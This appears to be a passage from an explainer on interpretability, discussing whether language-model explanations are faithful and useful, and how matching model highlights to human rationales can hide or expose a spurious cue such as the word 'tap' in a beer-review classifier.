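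Explanations can also help people make their own decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a language model's explanations as arguments for a person to assess, such as the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The people judging these explanations need the right expertise, because a layperson may accept medical terms that a doctor would recognise as nonsense. Herrewijnen and colleagues still insist that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation. But even a faithful explanation can be useless if it consists of scattered words that no reader can interpret.

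The other good reason to compare highlights with human ones is that a mismatch can expose a bad model. Carton and colleagues note that when human highlights turn out to be unfaithful, either the annotators missed something or the model may have learned a spurious association. If the beer classifier's explanation had faithfully highlighted "tap", its precision would have been zero and someone would have investigated. The program that imitated human highlights got a perfect score, which hid the problem. A good match reveals less about the classifier the more developers train explanations to match people.

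*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) objects to using human highlights as the standard because models may discover real patterns that people don't know about. It proposes measuring how well a model predicts from a limited share of the words. By that measure, "tap" would be an excellent rationale as long as the test reviews have the same bias as the training data. Comparison with human labels can't settle whether "tap" is a discovery or a mistake, but it does identify "tap" as a word to investigate. Researchers could replace "tap" with "bottle" in a few hundred reviews, or collect ratings of the same beer served on tap and from a bottle.
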